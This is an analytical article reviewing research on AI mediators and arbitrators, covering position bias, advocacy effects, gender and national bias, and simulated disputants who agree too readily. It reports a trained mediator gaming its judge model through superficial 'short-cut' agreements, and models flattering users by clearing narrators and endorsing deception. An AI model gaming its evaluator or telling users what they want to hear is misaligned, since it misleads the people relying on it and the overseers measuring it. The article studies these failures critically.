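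The researchers compared two mediators, both based on GPT-4.1. The generic one had a simple prompt for when to speak and another for what to say. The socially informed one followed a longer procedure:

1. It looked for four kinds of trouble: differing perceptions of the issues, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication.
2. It rated how strongly the situation called for an intervention, and spoke only if the rating passed a threshold.
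3. It considered three possible responses, drawing on facilitative, evaluative and other styles of mediation, and used the one it expected to work best.

GPT-4.1 also did the scoring. It inferred each party's position on each topic from what the party had written, and rated the agreement between each pair of parties from 0 to 1. The main measure, consensus change, is the average agreement over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten.

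| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially informed mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| No set style | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing (the hard cases) | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the hard cases, where consensus rose by 10.65 per cent with the socially informed mediator and 7.01 per cent with the generic one. The other results in the table are less impressive. Compared with no mediator, the socially informed one raised the agreement score by about 3.8 points when the parties were either competing or accommodating, made no difference when they had no set style, and lowered it by 4.2 points when they avoided conflict. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, reported without a margin of error, so the gains and the loss could be partly due to chance.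 The score also rewards a cooperative tone, so it can rise even if the parties are no closer on terms.

The abstract makes the socially informed mediator look slower than the generic one, because it lists the socially informed mediator first when comparing consensus but second when comparing speed. In the full results, the socially informed mediator responds in 3.71 seconds and the generic one in 15.98, a reduction of 77 per cent. The unit is also doubtful, because Liu and colleagues define response time as the number of turns between a drop in consensus and the mediator's next message. By that definition, a mediator that speaks often will seem quick to respond even if it has not detected the drop.

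GPT-4.1 rated the quality of each intervention, but its ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with the improvement in consensus that followed. Liu and colleagues suggest that entrenched parties reject good advice, and that a skilled mediator may bring disagreements into the open before resolving them. GPT-4.1 may also have given high ratings to messages that merely sounded like good mediation.

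### Learning to satisfy the judge

An automatic evaluator becomes a bigger problem when researchers also use it for training. For *ProMediConv*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 972 cases from 15 published Chinese books on mediation. They used language models to turn each account into a dialogue while keeping to its facts and the relevant law. The mediator's messages are labelled with 11 strategies, such as asking one party to take the other's perspective or appealing to both law and morality. The dialogues are reconstructions of real cases, not transcripts, and books for practitioners probably favour mediations that went well.

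Wei and colleagues trained a small model on these dialogues to choose the mediator's strategy, then trained it further on conversations with simulated disputants. A judge model rated whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been resolved, and these ratings served as the reward. In the final test, with a limit of 20 turns, the trained mediator resolved 90.7 per cent of disputes, compared with 85.9 per cent for the best untrained system. The test set was a tenth of the cases, so the difference amounts to about five disputes and could be due to chance.

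The same kind of judge determined success in the test, so the mediator may have learned to satisfy the judge rather than the disputants. Wei and colleagues found signs of this in what they call "Short-cut Resolution", where a mediator reaches a superficial agreement and ends the conversation before dealing with everyone's claims. To detect it, they measured how far each party's attitude moved along a four-stage scale from resistance towards readiness to settle. The trained mediator had the highest success rate, but it shifted attitudes by an average of 0.99 stages, compared with 1.09 for one of the untrained systems.

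A control condition gives further reason for doubt, because the simulated disputants seem to settle too easily. When the software picked the mediator's strategy at random in each turn, the mediator still resolved 67.7 per cent of the disputes. A competent model wrote the mediator's messages, so some success was to be expected, but two-thirds seems too high.

### Whether simulated groups agree more than people

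Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested this directly by having models replay 100 human group discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, and the players must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong.

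For each participant, Shao created a model player that started from that person's initial answer. The models then discussed the puzzle, and the same program scored the human and model groups. A group reached full consensus if all its members ended with the same answer, right or wrong.

How often the people agreed depends on how one counts. About a fifth of them never posted a message, and the original records simply carry forward their last known answer, which breaks many groups' consensus. By that count, only 24 per cent of the human groups agreed, and the models' surplus was 62 or 72 percentage points, depending on whether they ran in chat mode or in a slower reasoning mode. Shao considers two narrower comparisons more informative:

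| Comparison | Surplus in chat mode | Surplus in reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| 45 groups in which every person spoke | 34.1 points | 44.4 points |
| 98 groups, using only answers that people submitted | 34.0 points | 43.9 points |

Shao chose these comparisons after seeing the results, so they are sensitivity analyses rather than the planned test, but all four confidence intervals are well above zero. In the groups where everyone spoke, people reached full consensus 51 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the models in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode.

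Some of this agreement arose because each player had solved the puzzle, which has no counterpart in a dispute. In reasoning mode, 91 per cent of groups agreed even when players could not read one another's messages. In chat mode, hiding the messages cut consensus from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of the agreement came from the conversation. Knowing the puzzle's famous answer doesn't fully explain the agreement either. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words such as "maple" and "lantern", groups in reasoning mode still agreed 99 per cent of the time, and three-quarters of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

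It is uncertain how far this applies to mediation, because a player who gives in over a logic puzzle loses nothing, whereas a disputant may lose money. Shao also used models to replay five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer, and the models agreed less than the students had. That sample of 20 people is too small to be conclusive. In the jersey dispute, too, using a model as the buyer seemed to make impasse more common. Simulated disputants may therefore be too agreeable in some settings and too stubborn in others.

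### How a surplus of agreement distorts a mediator's score

Suppose that people would settle half of a set of disputes on their own and 60 per cent with a mediator's help. Now replace them with models that agree 34 points more often. The effect on the results depends on when the extra agreement appears:

| Invented settlement rates | People | Models that always agree more | Models that agree more only when a mediator proposes terms |
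|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| With a mediator | 60% | 94% | 94% |
| Apparent benefit of mediation | 10 points | 10 points | 44 points |

In both simulations, the mediator seems to succeed 94 per cent of the time when the true figure is 60. If the models always agree more readily than people, comparing disputes with and without a mediator removes the error, as long as the settlement rate has enough room to rise. A mediator who raised settlements among people from 50 to 80 per cent could add at most 16 points in this simulation, because the models already settle 84 per cent of disputes without one. If the models agree more readily only when a mediator makes a suggestion, the comparison makes the error worse, since most of the apparent benefit comes from their readiness to accept suggestions. A mediator that pushes for quick agreement would then look particularly good.

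ProMediate included conversations without a mediator, but the success rates for AgentMediation and ProMediConv have no such baseline. Researchers could adapt Shao's method to test the simulated disputants by giving pairs of models the stories and priorities of people from the recorded jersey disputes, then comparing how often the models and the people reach an impasse. Even without that test, simulations can expose faults that do not depend on how readily people agree, such as a mediator that fails to account for a quarter of the money.

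## Tests of whether party order, advocacy or choice of model decides who wins

Researchers have had models arbitrate the same disputes repeatedly while varying the order of the parties, the quality of the arguments made for them, or the model that decides. Other tests vary who the parties are or who describes the dispute.

### Bias and instability

An arbitrator has a one-sided bias if one side wins more often than its cases deserve. It is unstable if its verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the merits, whichever side benefits. A model can have either fault without the other. Deciding cases by coin toss would make it extremely unstable without favouring either side, and a model that always found for the landlord would be badly biased even though its verdicts never changed.

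A swap test can measure both. Suppose a model decides 100 invented disputes twice, once with each party presented first:

| Result of the two runs | Disputes | Runs won by the party presented first |
|---|---|---|
| The same party wins both times | 70 | 70 |
| Whoever comes first wins | 24 | 48 |
| Whoever comes second wins | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 118 of 200 |

The outcome changes in 30 per cent of the disputes, and the party presented first wins 59 per cent of the runs. If F is the share of disputes that go to whoever comes first and S the share that go to whoever comes second, then:

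share of outcomes that change = F + S

first party's win rate = 50% + (F − S) / 2

If the 30 order-dependent disputes had split 15 to 15, the model would have shown no position bias, because the first party would have won exactly half the runs. The model would still have been equally unstable, with just as many outcomes changing when the order changed.

Position bias becomes bias towards one kind of party when that kind always goes first. Many procedures start with the claimant, because a complaint has to come before the answer to it. If claimants win half of the 70 stable disputes, they win 35 + 24 = 59 of the 100 when they go first and 35 + 6 = 41 when they go second. A software developer who put the complaint at the top of the prompt would therefore give claimants 18 more wins than if it came second, probably without noticing.

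### Party order in hard legal cases

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of party order using 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Twenty model judges, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings, each decided who should win based on arguments written by other models. The researchers then reran the trials in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had argued against each other, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments.

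The winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. From each judge's rate of change and the first party's win rate, the formulas above give F and S:

| Judge | Outcome changed | Went to whoever came first | Went to whoever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 30.2% | 27.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24.1% | 19.0% | 5.2% |
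| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18.1% | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2% | 6.9% | 4.3% |

GPT-5 nano changed its verdict most often but had hardly any bias towards either position. Mistral Small changed its verdict less often, but nearly always in favour of the party that came second. A respondent who always comes second, after the claimant, would therefore do well with Mistral Small as judge and badly with the DeepSeek model.

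Suttle and Lillis report significant position bias in eight of the 20 judges, three towards the first party and five towards the second. Their published figures support only seven of these. The eighth, a Gemini model, chose the first party 51.3 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance (p = .74).

However, their test probably misses some real bias because it treats all 232 verdicts from a judge's 116 pairs of runs as independent. A pair with a stable outcome always gives one win to each position, so it provides no information about bias. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, the published percentages imply that 21 pairs changed, 18 in favour of the second party and 3 in favour of the first. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.15 per cent of the time, whereas the published test gives 5.7 per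 cent. The 0.15 per cent figure is a little too low because the trials reuse only 15 cases. Even so, it would be a mistake to conclude that large commercial models are free of position bias.

Some of the changes may have nothing to do with order, because models can give different answers to an identical prompt. Suttle and Lillis therefore also measured how often each judge reached its usual verdict when it was given no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget reached its usual verdict 92 per cent of the time. If it were equally consistent in every case, two runs of the same prompt would disagree 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15 per cent of the time, which is more than the 11 per cent of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached its usual verdict 97 per cent of the time, so the same calculation gives 6 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when the order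 was swapped. Order therefore clearly mattered for Claude but may not have mattered at all for Gemini. Repeating the full prompts in their original order would have been a better control.

The cases were also deliberately hard. A model's decisions should be more stable when one party is plainly right, as is probably true in many ordinary consumer disputes. But some of those disputes are close, and people are most likely to want a third party for the close ones.

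### When the better advocate wins

The main purpose of the experiment was to find out how much a judge's decision depends on who argues each side. Four models served as advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both parties in every case. The researchers then drew arguments at random, so each advocate represented strong and weak sides about equally often. A judge that ignored the advocacy would let each advocate win half the time. For a pair of advocates that won m₁ and m₂ of their n contests, the researchers define persuadability as:

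p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, p is 50/200 = 0.25. A p of 0 means it made no difference which advocate a party had, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

Every judge was persuadable, with p averaging between 0.08 and 0.20 over all pairs of advocates, so the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the judge was a large commercial model, the range was 66 to 79 per cent, which is still a substantial advantage for a party who can afford a better chatbot.

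Judges should respond to arguments, so a persuadability of zero would not be ideal. A better advocate may point out something relevant that the judge would have missed, and some evidence suggests this happened. When the researchers pitted an advocate against itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight match-ups, though only one result was significant on its own. But two law graduates who compared arguments without knowing the models' verdicts ranked the advocates differently. Both put GPT-5.1 first, and neither put GPT-4o last, although it consistently persuaded the models least. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their rankings are not a firm standard for judging the models.

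Some judges also responded to the number of points each advocate made. All four versions of Qwen, an open model, favoured the advocate who made more, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer.

A judge can have a low average score for persuadability and still be easily swayed. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but it changed its verdict in 58 per cent of the swap tests, and did so 82 per cent of the time when it heard an argument for only the side it had ruled against. It seems to have been bad at telling which of two arguments was stronger, so the better advocate gained little.

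### A human comparison

People also favoured whoever spoke first in one recent experiment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. People identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41 per cent when it spoke second, which means they believed the first speaker 59 per cent of the time in that order.

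The speaking order was fixed within each story, so this was not a true swap test. The real culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four stories. If the other two were harder to solve, the same gap would appear without any position bias. Most of the debates also contained a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, which shifted verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points on average. Order and advocacy therefore probably sway human arbitrators, but the experiment can't establish whether humans are better or worse than models. Suttle and Lillis point out that the right comparison for their own test would be with senior lawyers and judges, whom neither experiment tested.

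### Ninety-nine claims against a crypto exchange

Changing the model can also change who wins. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real customer claims against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Panels of online jurors had already decided the claims through a service called Kleros, and the models received the same decision rules.

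| Model | Consumer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

All three models found for the company in at least 86 per cent of cases and differed only in how often they did so, which does not support the post's conclusion that models can have "opposite leanings". The difference still matters a good deal to customers, at least 11 of whom would have won under Opus 4.7 and lost under ChatGPT.

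The two versions of Claude disagreed on 11 claims. In ten of these, the win moved from the consumer to the company, and in one it moved the other way. If either direction were equally likely, the 11 changes could fall in 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely patterns. One pattern has all 11 going to the company and 11 patterns have exactly ten, and the same number are equally lopsided towards the consumer. The chance of a split at least that lopsided is therefore:

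2 × (1 + 11) / 2,048 ≈ 1.2%

The post reports no repeat run of the same version, so some of the 11 changes may be noise. But noise should move about as many verdicts in each direction, so it is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Companies may win often because they are usually right, so a high win rate does not by itself prove bias. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, collected 6,000 online marketplace disputes, each decided by 17 human jurors. Sellers won 62.6 per cent of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that sellers know the rules better and have more easily verified evidence. A company that directly refunds its most obviously wronged customers will also leave mainly weaker claims for an arbitrator.

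The human jurors' verdicts on the Lemon claims would be a useful benchmark, but the post only links to the data and doesn't give the jurors' total. It does say that Claude's 14 consumer wins were closer to that total than ChatGPT's three, so the jurors must have found for at least nine consumers, and possibly many more. Their verdicts are also an odd standard of fairness. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *What can mediators learn from Kleros* (2022) explains that the jurors cannot discuss a case with one another, and that each has to think about how the others are likely to vote.

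All three authors have roles at Kleros, which sells dispute resolution to companies and governments. Federico Ast founded and runs it, William George directs its research, and Robert Dean sits on its supervisory board. The post recommends large, randomly chosen panels, which closely resemble Kleros's product. These ties don't make the counts wrong, but an independent team should repeat the test.

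### Whether a stricter burden of proof is bias

The paper attributes the shift between the two versions of Claude to the burden of proof, the rule about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In one claim, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication records linking the payment to them. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not done so.

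Requiring a claimant to prove their case is an ordinary legal rule, and an arbitrator who applies it consistently may simply be stricter. According to the paper, the one change in a consumer's favour followed from the same logic. On that view, Opus 4.7 was too generous.

However, the company holds the authentication records. A customer who did not make a payment can hardly prove it without them, so placing the burden on the customer rewards the company for withholding them. If the rules the models received clearly placed the burden on the customer, Opus 4.8 followed them better. But if the rules left it open, the model made a policy choice, and that choice helped the company in nearly every claim where it changed the result.

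According to the paper, Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. This is harder to defend as neutral strictness, because many legal systems read an ambiguous term in a standard contract against the party that drafted it, since that party could have made it clear.

A different kind of swap could help to distinguish strictness about proof from favouritism towards companies. A researcher could rewrite some of the disputes so that the company was the claimant, for instance because it said it had credited a customer's account by mistake. If Opus 4.8 then held the company to the same standard of proof as customers, it would be applying a burden of proof. If the company still won on thin evidence, the model would be favouring companies.

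Reading a model's reasons is a weaker test, because those reasons may not have produced the verdict. Suttle and Lillis noticed that their judges' verdicts occasionally contradicted the reasoning the judges had just given.

### From deciding to mediating

None of these experiments tested a mediator, whose proposal a party could refuse if it favored the other side. The test on the Lemon claims resembles mediation even less, because Kleros jurors never speak to the parties. Kluwer Mediation Blog calls that arrangement about as far from mediation as possible.

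The findings apply best to evaluative mediation, because predicting who would win in court is much the same task as deciding the case. If a model with the position bias from the invented swap test mediated claims for £1,000 and used its own win rates as the odds of winning in court, it would propose an average of £590 when claimants went first and £410 when they went second. The bias might be harder to notice than in arbitration, since £590 looks like a reasonable compromise and there is no losing party to complain. Researchers could check by giving a model mediator each dispute in both orders and comparing the sums it proposes.

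Findings about verdicts apply less to facilitative mediation. A facilitative model could still favour one side, for example by giving more space to whoever spoke first, but measuring that would require analysing its questions and summaries.

One part of the study by Suttle and Lillis is more relevant to a caucus, where the mediator hears only one party. They had the judges decide a case without arguments, then gave them an argument for the losing side only. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger reasoning budget, was given the argument in a fresh prompt, it reached the opposite verdict 11 per cent of the time. When the prompt also included its earlier decision, with the argument as the user's reply, it changed its verdict 55 per cent of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which they think largely disappears when two parties argue opposite sides. GPT-5.1, by contrast,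 was less likely to change its verdict when the prompt included its earlier decision.

### What the remedies can fix

Running each dispute in both orders is the simplest safeguard. If the same party wins both times, the verdict stands; otherwise, the dispute goes to a person. With the invented model, 30 disputes in every hundred would go to a person. Randomising the order needs only one run per dispute and would stop claimants as a group from benefiting, but chance would still decide those 30 disputes. A mediator's software could average the sums it proposed in the two orders.

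Using a better model reduces the effect of order but does not remove it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a request. When the answers swapped places, the smallest model changed its choice 32 per cent of the time and the stronger MiniMax models 12 to 15 per cent. These rates are similar to those for the legal cases, although the tests did not involve disputes between people.

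Using both party orders or randomising them does not address bias that is unrelated to order. For example, a model that always found for the company would still pass the swap test.

Ast and his co-authors hope that a panel of models will average out each model's leanings. This works if the models make different mistakes. Five judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently will reach the right majority verdict 84 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

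Models' errors overlap heavily. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated runs of the same small model, accuracy rose only from 46.3 per cent with one run to 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. Panels of models from different companies also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

The Lemon claims also show that a panel can't remove a lean that most of its members share. The two versions of Claude agreed on four consumer wins, and ChatGPT could have supplied the second vote for at most three more. A majority panel of the three models would therefore have found for four to seven consumers out of 99, fewer than the human jurors did.

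Panels may be more useful for limiting a company's power to choose its arbitrator. A company with hundreds of similar disputes can test several models on old cases and name the most favourable one in its terms, while a customer with one dispute cannot. If an independent body drew the models at random from an approved list, the company would lose that advantage, even if the models on the list favoured it on average.

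Wolters Kluwer's post also proposes that the record of each case identify the model and version, and that parties be able to challenge the choice. The 11 changed verdicts are a good reason to name the version as well as the model. But a customer who reads "Claude Opus 4.8" in a contract learns nothing about her chances unless someone has published how that version decides comparable claims. The named version may also be withdrawn. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could run their swap test, so they had to use its successor. A contract that named a withdrawn model would need a rule for choosing a replacement, which would have to go through the same tests before it decided any cases.

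## Tests of whether the parties' identity, or who tells the story, changes the verdict

A model that gives the same verdict whichever party is presented first could still judge a woman differently from a man who did the same thing. Researchers check for this with swap tests, which give the model two copies of a conflict that differ in one detail, such as a name, gender or country.

Suppose Emma wants to spend a couple's savings on a new kitchen and Jack wants to leave the savings alone. A researcher asks a model who is right, then swaps the names so that Jack is the spender. If the model sides with the spender both times, it favors spending the savings. If it sides with Emma both times, the names decided the verdict, and position bias can't explain this because the spender comes first in both versions.

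### Couples' disagreements

Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, used this method on 29 disagreements between spouses about matters such as childcare, money and having friends over. They filled the two roles with names from three lists: popular women's names, popular men's names, and gender-neutral names such as Robin and Charlie. This gave nine pairings, including same-gender ones. Each of 13 models had to say which spouse was right and could not answer "neither".

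A verdict for the first-named spouse scored −1 and a verdict for the second scored +1. Let S(W, M) be the average score when a woman's name came first and a man's second, and S(M, W) the average with the names exchanged. The bias towards women is then:

B = S(M, W) − S(W, M)

B is 0 if the names make no difference and 2 if the model always picks the woman. The share of disagreements that the woman wins is 50% + 25% × B.

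| Model | B | Woman wins against man |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 1.27 | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 0.70 | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 0.62 | 66% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.39 | 60% |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 0.22 | 55% |

All 13 models favoured women over people with neutral names, and people with neutral names over men. The table includes the most and least biased models. The test used only 29 scenarios, but Levy and colleagues found the same order when they repeated it on 80 new ones.

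They also found that the models favoured the spouse in the role traditionally given to the wife, regardless of that person's name. They call this a reversal of the stereotype, but it may partly reflect the merits of each spouse's position. In one scenario, a spouse insists that the other stay at home with the children, and the other wants the option to work. In another, a spouse comes home drunk and wants sex, and the other does not. A model could favour the second spouse in both cases without any gender bias. The comparison between names avoids this problem because men's and women's names each appeared in both roles.

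The researchers conclude that safety training reduces the bias, and they base this mainly on OpenAI's models, which became less biased from one version to the next. Results from the other models support the conclusion less strongly. Three of the seven models with safety training were more biased overall than four of the six without it.

### The same misconduct by a man and a woman

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,298 stories of bad behaviour. The wrongdoer tells each story and asks for the model's opinion. One narrator, who runs a small apiary with a partner, buys a stand with the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar and says the partner needs to trust the narrator's vision. The narrator is a woman with a boyfriend in one version and a man with a girlfriend in the other.

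The models gave open-ended answers, and Gemini 3 Pro scored each one for blame, empathy and other features. The table shows the average difference between answers to men and answers to women across the ten models. About half of its figures for public conflicts are averages of the published results for each model.

| Answers to men compared with answers to women | Conflicts between partners | Public conflicts |
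|---|---|---|
| Put all the blame on the narrator | 23 points more often | 6 points more often |
| Share of the answer spent correcting or accusing | 14 points higher | 9 points higher |
| Share of the answer showing empathy for the narrator | 9 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Punitive words | 3.3 more | 1.2 more |
| Severity of the misconduct, from 1 to 5 | 0.40 higher | 0.04 higher |

The difference in tone is probably real, although using a model as the scorer could have introduced bias. When Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, the direction of the difference was the same in 97.5 per cent of the comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without being told the narrator's gender, and their majority judgements matched the automatic scores 76 to 83 per cent of the time.

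The cause of this difference in blame is less clear, because in the conflicts between partners the wrongdoer's gender and the victim's gender changed together. The models may assign more blame to men, or to anyone who mistreats a woman. In the public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, only the narrator's gender changed, and the difference in blame was about a quarter as large. This is consistent with the victim's gender mattering, but the public stories also differed in other ways. Stories about same-sex couples would help distinguish the two explanations.

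The gap in full blame was slightly smaller for minor violence (19 points) than for invading a partner's privacy (26 points), where physical strength hardly matters. This weakens a possible defense of the difference, that men's violence is more dangerous on average.

Both studies found that models treat women more favourably in relationship conflicts. Their results can't be combined into one estimate, because one study counts verdicts between two people and the other measures how a model addresses someone who has plainly misbehaved. Their findings on training also differ. In a comparison of small Qwen models, Si and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions often made it more punitive towards men, and that letting it reason for longer did not reliably help. Neither study had models propose settlement terms, so it is unknown whether a woman would get better terms from a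 model mediator.

### Rival national accounts

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested for national bias using 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War. For each event, they gave four models a neutral description and two accounts, each from the viewpoint of a country involved: the United States, the United Kingdom, China or the Soviet Union. The models could choose either account, call both wrong or call both equally correct.

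The results for GPT-4o mini on 14 events involving the United States and China, with three runs for each event, show how much the choice depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | US account | Chinese account | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts without country labels | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| The same, with a request to be unbiased | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Accounts with the correct labels | 71% | 21% | 7% |
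| Accounts with the labels exchanged | 26% | 31% | 43% |
| No labels, model told to be a Chinese patriot | 5% | 95% | 0% |

The 81 per cent in the first row does not prove a bias, since the US account may have been more accurate or better argued. The researchers had other language models draft some of the accounts and then revised them, but they had no independent measure of which account deserved to win. They also don't describe swapping the order of the accounts, so the order may have affected the verdicts.

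Swapping the labels should separate the effect of the country from that of the content. If GPT-4o mini had judged only by the label or only by the content, one account would have kept a large lead. Instead, the model rejected both accounts 43 per cent of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 76 per cent of the time, probably because the swap made the prompt false. A defence of American sanctions labelled as Chinese misstates China's position, and a model trained on the history can detect the error. Swapping the names Emma and Jack creates no such error. An invented dispute between two companies over a late shipment would be a better test, because either company could plausibly come from either country.

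The correct labels affected the models differently. In disputes between the United Kingdom and the United States, they raised GPT-4o mini's preference for the US account from 76 to 91 per cent. They made Qwen2.5 72B more neutral, raising its share of "equally correct" answers from 9 to 73 per cent.

Asking for an unbiased answer had little effect on GPT-4o mini, and Salnikov and colleagues report small, inconsistent effects on the other models. But when told to be a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account at least 93 per cent of the time. Whoever writes a mediator's instructions can therefore bias it with one sentence, but probably can't make it impartial as easily.

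### When only one party tells the story

People often describe a conflict to a chatbot and ask what it thinks. The other party has no chance to reply, and the model may simply agree with whoever is asking.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models sided with the user. The models cleared the writer 51 per cent of the time on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, although the forum had judged all of these writers at fault. When users made general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed harmful acts, such as deception, in 47 per cent of responses to statements describing them.

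The article's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of three percentage-point differences (48, 51 and 47). If so, the relative increase on general advice is much larger than 49 per cent.

The result for the Reddit posts is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The researchers chose only posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be at fault, so a model that guessed at random would have cleared 50 per cent of them. The 51 per cent figure could come from flattery, poor judgement or disagreement with Reddit. The result for general advice is harder to explain by guessing.

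Cheng and colleagues then tested how affirmation affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o in an eight-round chat.

| Experiment | Participants | Willingness to repair the conflict | Belief in being right |
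|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 28% lower | 62% higher |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or to AI | 801 | 21% lower | 43% higher |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 10% lower | 25% higher |

The percentages compare people who received affirmation with people who received criticism. For the live chat, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the 10 per cent gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and the experiment can't show what effect a neutral model would have had.

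A later study did use a neutral model. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment with 1,099 people in which one conversation with a sycophantic model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from willingness to repair a conflict, so the studies don't contradict each other. But the harm from a single sycophantic conversation may be smaller than the comparison with a critical model suggests.

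Participants in the 2025 version also used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic model as for the critical one. A party who has received only support may therefore sincerely report that the mediator was fair, which is another reason not to treat fairness ratings as evidence of impartiality.

### The same conflict from each side in turn

A researcher can test whether a model sides with the narrator by having each party tell the story. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 conflicts from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests for sycophancy that also draws on the Reddit forum. For example, in one version of a conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother describes a much-needed night out with her colleagues.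 The model had to say, without explanation, whether the narrator was in the wrong.

Klem and Peters ran each pair through the companies' consumer chat websites and through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which developers use to build products.

| Model | Both narrators cleared, API | Both narrators cleared, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
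| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The two columns differ enough that test results from one are a poor guide to the other. This matters because a mediation platform would normally use an API, while the parties get their private advice from the websites.

Klem and Peters treat clearing both narrators as inconsistent. That is usually reasonable, since the forum had blamed one of the two, but some quarrels are misunderstandings in which neither person did anything wrong. The figures also leave out how often a model blamed both narrators. If C is the share of pairs in which it cleared both and D the share in which it blamed both, then:

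share of narrators cleared = 50% + (C − D) / 2

With C at 11 per cent, Gemini would have no bias towards narrators if D were also 11 per cent. If D were 30 per cent, Gemini would clear only 40.5 per cent of narrators, a bias against them. For DeepSeek's API, D can't exceed 18 per cent, so the model must have cleared at least 82 per cent of narrators, which shows a strong bias towards them or at least great reluctance to blame them.

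Models seem to side with the user more as a conversation goes on. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared models' answers to the two sides of romantic conflicts. The answers differed modestly between the original and reversed perspectives at first, but the differences grew in follow-up answers as the models increasingly accepted the user's premises and moral position. Moral sycophancy increased much less for Gemini 3 Flash than for GPT-5 Mini.

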